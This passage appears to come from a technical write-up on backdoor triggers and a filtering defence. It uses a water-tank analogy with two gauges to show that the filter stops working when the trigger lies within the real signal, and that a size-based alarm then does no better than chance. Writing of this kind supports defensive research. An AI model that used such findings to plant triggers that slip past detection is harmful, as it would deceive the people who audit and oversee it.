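Performance recovered fully at η = 1 and less as η fell. An alarm based on the size of the removed part did no better than chance when the trigger overlapped the real signal, although a nonlinear classifier could still separate triggered from clean data perfectly.

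In the tank, raising one gauge and lowering the other by the same amount gives η = 1. Raising only one gives η of about 0.71 and leaves the filtered reading wrong by half the change. If the trigger is a real water level between 0.50 and 0.51 metres, both gauges move together, so η is zero and the filter passes the trigger on unchanged. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate η in advance.
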